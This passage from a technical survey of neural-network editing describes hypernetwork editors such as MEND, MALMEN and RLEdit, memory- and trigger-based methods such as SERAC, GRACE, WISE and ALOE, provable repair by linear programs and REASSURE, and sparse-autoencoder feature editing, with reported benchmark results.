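MEND takes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as input. If a weight matrix has $d=10{,}000$ rows and columns, its gradient has $d^2=100$ million entries. Even a linear editor that took in all of them and returned two vectors of length $d$ would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion.

But the gradient for one token is the outer product $\delta u^\top$ of the output's gradient and the incoming activation, so these two vectors contain the same information in only $2d=20{,}000$ numbers. A full linear map from 20,000 numbers to 20,000 would still need 400 million weights, so MEND writes each map as a product of two thin matrices. With an inner dimension of 100, for example, the two matrices have 4 million weights in total.

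An edit then proceeds as follows.

1. The model processes the question, and MEND records $u$ for every matrix it may edit. Backpropagating the loss on the new answer gives each $\delta$.
2. MEND normalizes the two vectors, joins them into one vector $z$, and passes it through two small layers:

$$h=z+\sigma\big(s_1\odot(U_1V_1z+b)+o_1\big),\qquad g(z)=h+\sigma\big(s_2\odot U_2V_2h+o_2\big)$$

3. It splits the output into new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$ and changes the matrix, with a learned step size $\alpha$:

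$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$$

When the text has several tokens, MEND converts each token's pair separately and adds the results, so an edit may have a rank of 10 or even 100.

The output for another activation $u'$ moves by $-\alpha\tilde\delta(\tilde u^\top u')$. MEND can learn from its practice edits to change $\tilde u$ so that it has less unwanted overlap with $u'$, much as ROME does with $C^{-1}$. It can also adjust $\tilde\delta$.

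$U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, so an untrained MEND returns its normalized input, and the resulting edit is close to a fine-tuning step. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, but each layer has its own scales $s$ and offsets $o$. Editing every MLP layer of a transformer therefore requires only two editors, one for each matrix shape.

Each training example supplies an edit $(x_e,y_e)$, an equivalent input $x_e'$ with answer $y_e'$, and a random other input $x_{loc}$. MEND makes the edit and then measures two losses on the edited model:

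$$L_e=-\log p_{\tilde W}(y_e'\mid x_e'),\qquad L_{loc}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\big)$$

Training minimizes $0.1\,L_e+L_{loc}$ by adjusting only the editor's weights. It took less than a day on one graphics card, even for a model with 11 billion weights.

### MEND on small and large models

Mitchell and colleagues tested editing on fact-checking, question answering and text generation. In the generation task, the model had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten given tokens, and the equivalent input was the same passage with its beginning cut off. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on edited and equivalent inputs together. Penalized fine-tuning adds $L_{loc}$ to its loss.

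| Model (weights) | Task | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, penalized | Editable Training | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82M) | Generation | 29 | 17 | 93 | 25 | 86 |
| BERT-base (110M) | Fact-checking | 76 | 64 | 99 | 95 | >99 |
| BART-base (139M) | Questions | 96 | 89 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | Generation | 55 | 40 | – | 0 | 81 |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | Questions | 58 | 55 | – | 3 | 88 |
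| GPT-J (6B) | Generation | 80 | 36 | – | 1 | 88 |
| T5-XXL (11B) | Questions | 87 | 85 | – | 4 | 89 |

Editable Training did at least as well as MEND on two of the three small models, and MEND's advantage is that it still works on the large ones. The MEND paper's claim that only MEND edits models above 10 billion weights effectively is too strong. On T5-XXL, fine-tuning's success rate came within two points of MEND's, and neither method lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by as much as a tenth of a point. The claim is better supported on GPT-J, where MEND succeeded more often than fine-tuning and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.03 rather than 0.13.

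On distilGPT-2, MEND's success fell from 86% to 27% without its special initialization and to 2% without normalization. Sharing editors between layers reduced performance very little. Editing attention matrices instead of MLP matrices lowered success on GPT-J from 88% to 54%. KnowledgeEditor, by contrast, learned to concentrate its changes in the attention matrices of a small question-answering model, so where a learned editor makes its changes is weak evidence of where they work best.

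MEND's errors often involved questions closely related to the edit. After an edit to a T5 model with 770 million weights that made Opel the maker of the Astra, the model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though not the Mustang. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to the random inputs in $L_{loc}$, which are too unlike the edit for the editor to learn to distinguish it from related questions. This probably also explains why MEND's edits spread to neighbouring subjects on CounterFact.

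### Thousands of edits at once

MEND makes several edits together by computing a weight change for each one and adding the changes. On BART-base, the success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute this drop to the changes cancelling each other out.

Weight changes that work separately can interfere when added together, as a matrix with a single row shows. Suppose one edit should raise the output for the key $(1,0)$ by 4, and its editor produces the change $(4,0)$. Another should lower the output for $(1,1)$ by 4, and its editor produces $(-2,-2)$. Each change works alone, but their sum, $(2,-2)$, raises the first output by only 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The change $(4,-8)$ would achieve both edits.

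Tan and colleagues' method, MALMEN, finds this combined change. It uses MEND's network to propose a change $S_j$ for each key $u_j$, but keeps only its intended effect on the output, $d_j=S_ju_j$. With the keys as the columns of $U$ and the effects as the columns of $D$, it solves

$$S^*=\arg\min_S\|SU-D\|^2+\lambda\|S\|^2=DU^\top\big(UU^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

This is close to MEMIT's formula, with $\lambda I$ in place of the statistics of old keys. MALMEN relies on training to protect old knowledge, and it also learns $\lambda$. To save memory, it backpropagates through the language model first and then through the editor in batches, which gives the same gradient as doing both together.

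With 512 simultaneous edits to GPT-2, adding together the separate weight changes gave 52% success, while MALMEN gave 99.7%. On GPT-J, MALMEN made 8,192 edits with 99.7% success on the edited questions and 92.8% on rewordings, outperforming MEMIT. It took 12 hours to make 16,384 edits, including the editor's training, while MEMIT took 34 hours. However, MALMEN did not teach the model to answer the reverse of an edited question, so an edit that gives Paris as the capital of France may not help it answer which country Paris is the capital of.

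### Edits one after another

A company that corrects its model every week cannot wait to collect 16,384 edits and apply them together. It has to edit sequentially, which is harder for a learned editor because the editor is trained to convert gradients from one fixed set of weights, and every edit changes those weights. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for earlier hypernetworks at around 100 successive edits.

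Their own method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences. At step $t$ the editor receives a gradient from the model as previous edits have left it, proposes a change $\Delta_t$, and incurs the loss

$$\sum_{i=t-k}^{t}\mu^{t-i}\Big(L_e^{(i)}+\lambda L_{loc}^{(i)}\Big)+\eta\|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The sum includes the last $k$ edits, with less weight on older ones, so the editor learns to preserve recent edits. Training updates the editor only after a full sequence of edits. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward, although training follows the gradient of the total loss.

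*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second hypernetwork that uses the gradients to select about half of the editable layers for each edit. This hypernetwork is rewarded for how much its selection improves on editing all of those layers. The table shows results, in per cent, for LLaMA3-8B after 8,000 CounterFact or zsRE edits made one at a time.

| Method | zsRE: efficacy | Paraphrase | Unrelated | CounterFact: efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
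|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 89.8 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| MALMEN | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 73.1 | 66.4 | 48.5 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 66.5 | 55.7 | 45.7 |

Training on sequences of edits was decisive on zsRE. Accuracy on unrelated questions rose above the unedited model's, perhaps because thousands of edits also taught the model the question format. AlphaEdit had done far better in its own tests, which used fewer edits and applied them in batches.

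The CounterFact results are poor for every method. AlphaEdit leads on all three measures, but even its neighbourhood score is near 50%. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, HiEdit reached 32% and AlphaEdit 12%, while HiEdit's accuracy on neighbours fell from 22% to 11%. *HiEdit* therefore provides strong evidence for learned sequential editing only on zsRE. *HoReN*, which stores its corrections in an added memory, kept its overall zsRE score above 0.93 through 50,000 edits.

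Wang and colleagues designed HiEdit on the assumption that different facts are stored in different layers. Selecting layers at random during both training and editing lowered efficacy by only two points but reduced accuracy on unrelated questions from 48% to 34%, so the choice of layers matters mainly for locality. The learned selector chose layer 13 for over 88% of facts, so much of its benefit might come from a good fixed set of layers. A comparison with random selection cannot rule this out.

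### Training for the consequences of a fact

A learned editor also depends on training edits that resemble the later ones. MEND is trained on rewordings, so its training does not reward a model for using a new fact in reasoning. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaced the rewordings with questions about the fact's consequences. If the new fact is that Keir Starmer has become prime minister, a training question might ask what year the prime minister was born. The editor's input is the gradient for the whole sentence that states the fact, and $L_e$ becomes the average loss on these questions.

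RippleEdit is a collection of edits with questions about related facts. The hardest questions are those whose answer does not appear in the new fact. A Llama model with one billion weights answered 9.2% of these correctly before editing, 8.2% after editing with MEND, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Many of the remaining failures may concern people and places that the model knew too little about.

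Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test from real entities and relations that models mostly know. Each new fact connects an invented person or company to three real entities. For example, it might name the country where the person was born, and a question might ask for that country's currency. They edited a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and varied whether the editor's training had included the real entities and the relations in the questions.

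| Method | Both seen in training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| MEND | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

The training questions account for most of the gain. In a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, replacing these questions with rewordings lowered the first score from 56.7% to 10.6%. But the larger editor, with 3.4 billion weights and more than seven times as many practice edits, gained almost nothing when both the entities and the relations were new. It seems to have learned more about which answers to prepare for familiar kinds of question than about how to make a fact available for reasoning in general. Each test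 made only one edit, so the results don't show whether its consequences would remain after later edits.

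## Corrections confined to chosen inputs: memories, added neurons and provable patches

A rank-one edit or a learned weight change alters a matrix that every input passes through, so the editor has to limit its side effects. The alternative is to leave the original network $f_0$ in place and add a correction $g$ with a switch:

$$f_e(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)&\text{if } x \text{ triggers a stored edit}\\ f_0(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

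An input that doesn't trigger the correction gets exactly the original answer, however crude the correction is. Locality and generality therefore both depend on the trigger, because a rewording that fails to set it off also gets the old answer. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls deciding which inputs should trigger the correction the *address problem*, and producing the new answer the *write problem*. For example, an edit to someone's birthplace should apply to every way of asking where that person was born, but not to questions about their employer.

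### A memory and a second model

After their work on MEND, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) stopped changing weights in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. Their system, SERAC, stores each edit as text and adds two networks to the base model. The first is a *scope classifier*, which estimates the probability that a new input is within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second network, a language model usually smaller than the base model, reads that edit and the input and answers. Otherwise the base model answers. Both added networks learn from practice edits with examples of inputs inside and outside the scope.

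An edit is only text, so it can take forms other than a question with an answer. The line "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" alone made a small chatbot express negative opinions about bananas. The order of the edits doesn't matter. The same trained editor worked on T5 models of several sizes.

The team also tested scope with harder questions than rewordings. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the model should also answer "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and reject the claim that Theresa May holds the office. The out-of-scope questions were closely related to the edit, so an edit about the class of the USS Lawrence should not change the answer for the USS Sumner. With ten edits to a T5 model of 770 million weights, SERAC gave the intended answer to 91% of in-scope questions, compared with 52% for the best of the other methods, and changed 2.8% of the out-of-scope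 answers.

Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier. It recognized 85.5% of the harder in-scope questions, while the second model answered 98.7% of them correctly when given the right edit. On a fact-checking task, the classifier rejected only 70.6% of the near misses. Many of these claims contain numbers, and a classifier that turns each text into a single vector may barely distinguish 105,000 deaths from 111,000. A classifier that read the edit and the claim together cut the share of wrongly changed verdicts from 25% to 7%, but this classifier has to run once for every stored edit.

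### One neuron for each mistake

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, put the switch inside the network. For every token that the model gets wrong, they add one neuron to the last MLP layer. If $q$ is the vector entering the layer, the new output is

$$\text{MLP}(q)+\sigma(q^\top k_p+b_p)\,v_p$$

The key $k_p$ and the bias $b_p$ form the trigger, and $v_p$ is the correction. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron adds nothing when $q^\top k_p+b_p$ is negative. The team chose the last layer because no later layer can cancel the correction.

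Training a patch combines three aims. The model should give the right answer, the neuron should respond strongly to the mistaken input, and it should stay quiet on 40,000 stored activations from other inputs. The last aim, which the team calls the memory loss, turned out to be essential. In a question-answering model with 139 million weights, runs of about 139 corrections gave these results:

| Method | Corrections still working at the end | Carried over to rewordings | Test accuracy, relative to the original |
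|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 43% | 68% | 91.0% |
| Added neurons | 99% | 82% | 99.6% |
| Added neurons without the memory loss | 21% | 94% | 15.4% |

Without the memory loss, the neurons responded to many unrelated inputs. This helped with rewordings and ruined nearly everything else.

Even well-trained triggers sometimes fire on unrelated inputs, and these errors add up over many edits. In one run of 2,308 edits, which enlarged the model by 4.5%, test accuracy fell to 94.8% of its original level. A variant of SERAC kept only 69% on the same stream of questions, compared with 90% on the short runs. As a memory grows, each unrelated question has more chances to match a stored edit by mistake. If each edit wrongly matched one unrelated question in a thousand, independently of the others, a memory of 1,000 edits would wrongly match $1-0.999^{1000}=63\%$ of unrelated questions.

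### Stored activations with a radius

Both methods need examples of inputs that the edit should leave alone. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, wanted to edit with nothing but the mistakes and their corrections. For each edit, GRACE stores the activation that entered a chosen layer (the key), a vector to replace the layer's output (the value), and a radius. A hundred steps of gradient descent find a value that makes the model give the right answer. When a new activation $h$ arrives, GRACE looks up the nearest key $k_i$ and returns its value if

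$$\|h-k_i\|<\epsilon_i$$

Otherwise the layer works as before. In GPT-style models, GRACE compares and replaces only the activation at the prompt's last token.

Every radius starts at the same size, $\epsilon_{init}$, and later edits adjust it. If a new mistake lies farther from the nearest key than that key's radius plus $\epsilon_{init}$, GRACE adds a new entry for it. If it lies closer and needs the same answer as that key, GRACE widens the existing radius. If it lies closer but needs a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

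An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows the uses and limits of a radius. The edit changes the model's answer for the prime minister of the UK to Andy Burnham, and the initial radius is 3.

| Question | Activation | Distance from the key | Should the edit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | $(0,0)$ | 0 | Yes |
| Who is the prime minister of India? | $(2,0)$ | 2 | No |
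| Who heads the British government? | $(0,5)$ | 5 | Yes |

The circle misses the paraphrase but contains the question about India, which now gets the answer "Andy Burnham". No radius fixes both errors, since any circle that reaches the paraphrase also contains the question about India. If a user reports the error about India, GRACE adds an entry for that question and shrinks both radii to 1. If another user then reports the error on the paraphrase, its distance of 5 exceeds $1+3$, so GRACE gives it a separate entry.

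A different measure of distance would separate the two questions. In this example, the first coordinate happens to encode the country and the second the wording. Multiplying the second by 0.2 puts the paraphrase at distance 1 and leaves India at 2, so a radius of 1.5 includes the paraphrase and excludes India. SERAC's classifier learns a measure of similarity from examples, whereas GRACE uses the layer's distances unchanged.

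Those distances worked well in a T5 model with 60 million weights. GRACE made 1,000 zsRE edits with 137 keys, because many questions fell within an existing radius and needed the same answer. At the end, the model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its original task, down from 0.72. The other models needed more keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to produce true sentences in place of false ones in biographies that GPT-3 had written. These 1,392 edits required 1,341 keys, because each sentence was a different answer.

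Anyone can inspect the stored entries or remove one without affecting the model, which is a practical advantage over a weight change. But the entries correct answers in isolation. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID but leaves the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

### A side memory

GRACE's distances were much less useful in larger models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tested GRACE on LLaMA-2-7B and found that edits carried over to 36% of rewordings after a single edit and 8% after 1,000. They suspect that the last token's activation is a poor measure of meaning in a model trained to predict the next word. The splitting rule may also contribute, because it shrinks radii whenever edits with different answers lie close together.

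WISE stores its corrections in weights instead. It copies the matrix $W$ of one MLP layer and makes all edits to the copy, $W'$, by gradient descent. An input with activation $a$ uses the copy only if the two matrices give sufficiently different outputs for it:

$$\|(W'-W)\,a\|>\epsilon$$

An additional routing loss trains the copy to respond strongly to edited inputs and weakly to others. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the smallest response to any edited input, so a single weak response lowers the threshold for every input.

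Many edits to one matrix would still interfere with each other. WISE therefore splits them into groups, trains each group on its own random subset of the copy's weights (20% in the best setting with two groups), and merges the results. Where two groups changed the same weight in opposite directions, the merge keeps the changes in one direction and ignores the others.

The table gives zsRE results on LLaMA-2-7B. DEFER is a simplified relative of SERAC that Hartvigsen and colleagues adapted to learn without practice edits.

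| Method | 1 edit: reliability | Generality | Locality | 1,000 edits: reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFER | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| WISE without the routing loss | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

WISE greatly improves on GRACE's generality, but more than a fifth of its edits no longer work at the end. The routing loss accounts for part of this, since removing it raises reliability and generality by seven points each but greatly lowers locality. The perfect locality scores are limited evidence because the unrelated inputs came from Natural Questions, a general collection of search queries. They don't test whether the trigger distinguishes a question about Britain's prime minister from one about India's.

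Another version of WISE keeps several side memories and uses the one that responds most strongly. After 3,000 edits, its three scores averaged 0.73. If it had always chosen the right memory, the average would have been 0.82. Editing layer 26 of the model's 32 worked well, while editing the first or last layers could lower locality to 0.096.

### Training the trigger directly

*ALOE*, from September 2026, makes the trigger itself the main object of training. It adds a gate and a correction for each edit to one MLP layer:

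$$Wh+\sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i$$

The gate $g_i$ compares the direction of the activation $h$ with a learned address and is exactly zero when their similarity is below a threshold. Its training examples include rewordings, unrelated inputs and questions about another property of the same subject. Li and colleagues then adjust the addresses using activations recorded while the model generates text, because these differ from those produced by prepared prompts.

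Across three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and three test sets of 839 to 1,301 edits, reliability was 95.5–99.9% and locality at least 98.1%, but generality was only 22–47%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a gate opened to 0.86 on average for the original request and to 0.06 for a rewording. The high locality is mainly due to the thresholds, but they can't make an edit apply to a rewording whose activation lies far from the learned address.

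GRACE did even worse in this comparison. On Qwen3-8B, it gave the new answer to at most about 1% of rewordings. AlphaEdit, which has no trigger, handled 80–90% of rewordings on Llama-3.1-8B, with locality between 33% and 58%. On Llama-2-7B, however, AlphaEdit reached 89% generality on zsRE with perfect locality, which ALOE did not match.

A memory can score well on rewordings. HoReN's overall score on zsRE implies a generality of at least 0.80 even after 50,000 edits. However, the rewordings in zsRE are rather close to the original questions, so this result provides little evidence about more distant consequences of an edit.

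### The smallest repair as a linear program

Nobody can list in advance the inputs that will set off a learned trigger. In research on safety-critical networks, such as those that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, the user instead specifies an exact set of inputs and wants a proof that the repaired network behaves correctly on all of them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to one layer that meets such a specification. In a ReLU network, every neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a given input $x$, we can write this pattern as diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ of ones and zeros. Leaving out the biases, a network with three weight matrices computes

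$$N(x)=W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1x$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $W_2$ changes the values that flow through the network and can also switch neurons on or off, which changes $D_2$. This double effect makes finding the smallest repair NP-hard, even for a single layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by running two copies of the network. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines $D_1$ and $D_2$. The *value channel* uses these patterns but has its own weights, and the repair changes only those. The output then changes by exactly

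$$W_3D_2\,\Delta\,D_1W_1x$$

which is linear in $\Delta$. If the specification consists of linear inequalities, such as "the score for squirrel is at least as high as every other score", the whole problem becomes a *linear program*: minimize the size of $\Delta$ subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

The paper's small example has one input and one output. The network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. With $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ for the changes to three of the first layer's weights, the first output falls by $0.5\Delta_2$ and the second rises by $1.5(\Delta_3-\Delta_2)+\Delta_4$. The conditions then become

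$$0.6\le\Delta_2\le 1$$
$$0.8\le 1.5(\Delta_3-\Delta_2)+\Delta_4\le 1$$

The first condition requires $\Delta_2$ to be at least 0.6. This lowers the second output further, and the smallest change that brings it back up is $\Delta_3=1.13$ with $\Delta_4=0$. The repaired network returns −0.8 and −0.2.

For a finite list of inputs and a chosen layer, a solution to the program guarantees that the repaired network meets every condition on the list with the smallest possible change to that layer's value weights. The size of the change is either the sum of the absolute changes to individual weights or the largest of them. If the program has no solution, no change to those weights can meet the conditions. Both guarantees also hold for smooth nonlinearities, with a linear approximation around each activation replacing the ones and zeros.

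In piecewise-linear networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as all points on a line or in a polygon. The activation channel never changes, so the boundaries between regions with different activation patterns stay fixed. The output is linear within each region, so checking the region's corners is enough. In practice, the team could find these regions only for one- and two-dimensional sets of inputs. The collision-avoidance network they repaired has five inputs, so they proved its safety only on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space.

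The proof covers only the specified inputs. Other inputs still pass through the changed value weights, so their outputs can change too. The proof also doesn't make a repair generalize better. The team repaired a digit classifier on 100 lines, each running from a clear picture to a foggy version. Accuracy rose by 43 percentage points on other foggy digits and fell by 2.4 on clear ones. Fine-tuning with the better of two learning rates gained 60 points on foggy digits and lost 3.2 on clear ones, without any guarantee for the points along the lines.

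### A patch that fades outside a region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, which adds a small patch network to a ReLU network and limits where the correction acts. REASSURE first finds the region $A$ around the faulty input in which the same neurons stay active. The network is linear on $A$, so a linear program can find a linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the output acceptable for every input in $A$ while keeping the largest correction as small as possible.

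A second function, $s(x)$, equals 1 inside $A$ and falls steeply to 0 outside. If $K$ is an upper bound on the size of $p$, the patch is

$$h(x)=\sigma\big(p(x)+Ks(x)-K\big)-\sigma\big(-p(x)+Ks(x)-K\big)$$

Inside $A$, where $s=1$, this is $\sigma(p)-\sigma(-p)=p$. Where $s=0$, neither bracket can be positive, so the patch is exactly zero.

Suppose a network with one input returns 2.5 everywhere between 0 and 1, and 2 is the highest acceptable output. Then $p=-0.5$ and $K=0.5$. If $s$ falls to zero over a distance of 0.1, the patch subtracts 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, 0.25 at 1.05, and nothing at 1.1 or above. The output stays continuous, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair can make it jump at the boundary between two regions.

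Fu and Li prove that REASSURE always finds a patch and that the patched network meets the specification throughout the repaired region. If $s$ falls steeply enough, three more guarantees hold:

- outputs in regions that do not touch $A$ stay exactly the same;
- neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it;
- no repair that is also linear on $A$ has a smaller maximum effect on the output.

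The paper proves that a steep enough slope exists but gives no formula for it.

The two papers repaired networks of the following sizes. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on ordinary data. For the first row, this is the change on inputs that the network had already handled correctly.

| Method | Network | Weights | Repaired inputs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
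| Linear program | Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,350 | 10 flat slices | 0 |
| Linear program | Handwritten digits | 88,010 | 100 lines | −2.4 |
| Linear program | SqueezeNet, 9 classes | 727,626 | 752 photographs | −5.3 |
| REASSURE | Collision avoidance (HCAS) | about 3,000 | 87 regions | −0.1 |
| REASSURE | Handwritten digits | about 270,000 | 100 pictures | +1.0 |
| REASSURE | AlexNet, 10 classes | about 60 million | 50 photographs | −1.8 |

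On SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and reported the result for the one that did the least damage. Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs reduced accuracy by at least 13 points. When Fu and Li ran the linear-program method on their own AlexNet task, accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with 1.8 for REASSURE.

REASSURE's gain of one percentage point on handwritten digits comes entirely from correcting 100 faulty pictures that were themselves taken from the test set of 10,000. Likewise, correcting 50 pictures added half a point. In a space with 784 dimensions, the region around one picture probably contains no other test picture, so the repair is almost perfectly local but hardly generalises.

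The AlexNet result has weaker guarantees. A patch on the raw pixels would have been enormous, so Fu and Li attached it near the end of the network, where it still added about 500,000 weights. The patch is therefore confined to a region of the network's internal features, and pictures that look quite different may fall in the same region.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) repairs regions that matter more for images. Its method, PatchPro, covers every picture that differs from a given one by at most a fixed amount in each pixel, which is where an attacker would look for small changes that fool the classifier. An indicator checks whether an input lies in such a neighbourhood and, if so, switches on a patch network trained for it. During training, a verifier computes an upper bound on how far any wrong class could outscore the right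 one. Once the bound is negative for every wrong class, the whole neighbourhood is provably safe, but if training ends before that, the repair has no guarantee. For inputs outside all the neighbourhoods, PatchPro picks patches by a rule of thumb, so the proof doesn't extend to them.

Solving larger linear programs would not be enough to extend provable patches to language models. REASSURE requires a piecewise-linear network, and most recent language models use smooth nonlinearities. Even for a piecewise-linear language model, a proof would need a precise description of the inputs it covers. A range of pixel values is easy to write as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to do the same for all the ways of asking who governs Britain.

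## Editing through interpretable features and weight components

Most editing methods start from an example of what the model should do. An editor who knows what part of the network does can start from that part instead, as Bau and colleagues did when they zeroed the GAN units that drew watermarks. This works well only if the part does one recognizable thing. Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for units that each do one thing, first in the activations and more recently in the weights.

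### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each fixed direction $v_i$ is a *feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training reduces this error and penalizes the activations $f_i$, which drives most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the vector has entries. Because few features are active at once, a person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. The errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the model's activations.

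### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier that relied on gender when it was meant to identify profession. They trained it on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so a rule based on gender fit the data as well as one based on profession.

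Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's success on the training data would change if each feature were zero. Marks and colleagues approximate this by averaging gradients between zero and the feature's actual value, much as Dai and colleagues scored knowledge neurons. This selected 67 features.
2. A person inspects the passages that activate each feature and the tokens it makes more or less likely, then decides whether it bears on the task. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
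3. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier further on the same one-sided data.

The team tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy on profession.

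| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

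The concept bottleneck classifies a biography by how closely its activations match a set of named concepts. SHIFT beat it on every measure and, with further training, nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The further training didn't make the classifier use gender again, presumably because the gender features stayed at zero. Features chosen by human judgement gave the same accuracy on profession as 55 features chosen with the help of balanced labels, and higher accuracy on the worst group.

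Marks and colleagues gave up on running SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Removing the 55 neurons most responsible for gender predictions helped much less than removing the same number of features. But this comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because it can take many more neurons than features to account for a behaviour. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

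With SHIFT, unlike Santurkar's method, the user can discover which concept causes the error by reading the list of features. But it needs an autoencoder for each part of the model the user wants to inspect. These autoencoders also have to run alongside the model, because SHIFT subtracts features from the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged.

### Graffiti and freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 features by hand. Early-layer features mostly represent colours and lines, and later ones represent objects and their parts. To explain a prediction, they pick the last-layer features that most affect the score for a class, then work backwards, keeping the features in each layer that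 most affect those already chosen.

In an ordinary vision transformer, the chosen features accounted for 94% of the class score, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 61% for neurons chosen in the same way. For the ImageNet class "freight car", one of the features driving the prediction represents graffiti. This feature is spurious, because graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. A person who finds it in the list can remove it without first having to suspect graffiti and test the suspicion by pasting graffiti onto pictures.

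### Splitting the weights into components

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain but doesn't identify the weights that put it there. *Parameter decomposition* looks for readable parts in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$$

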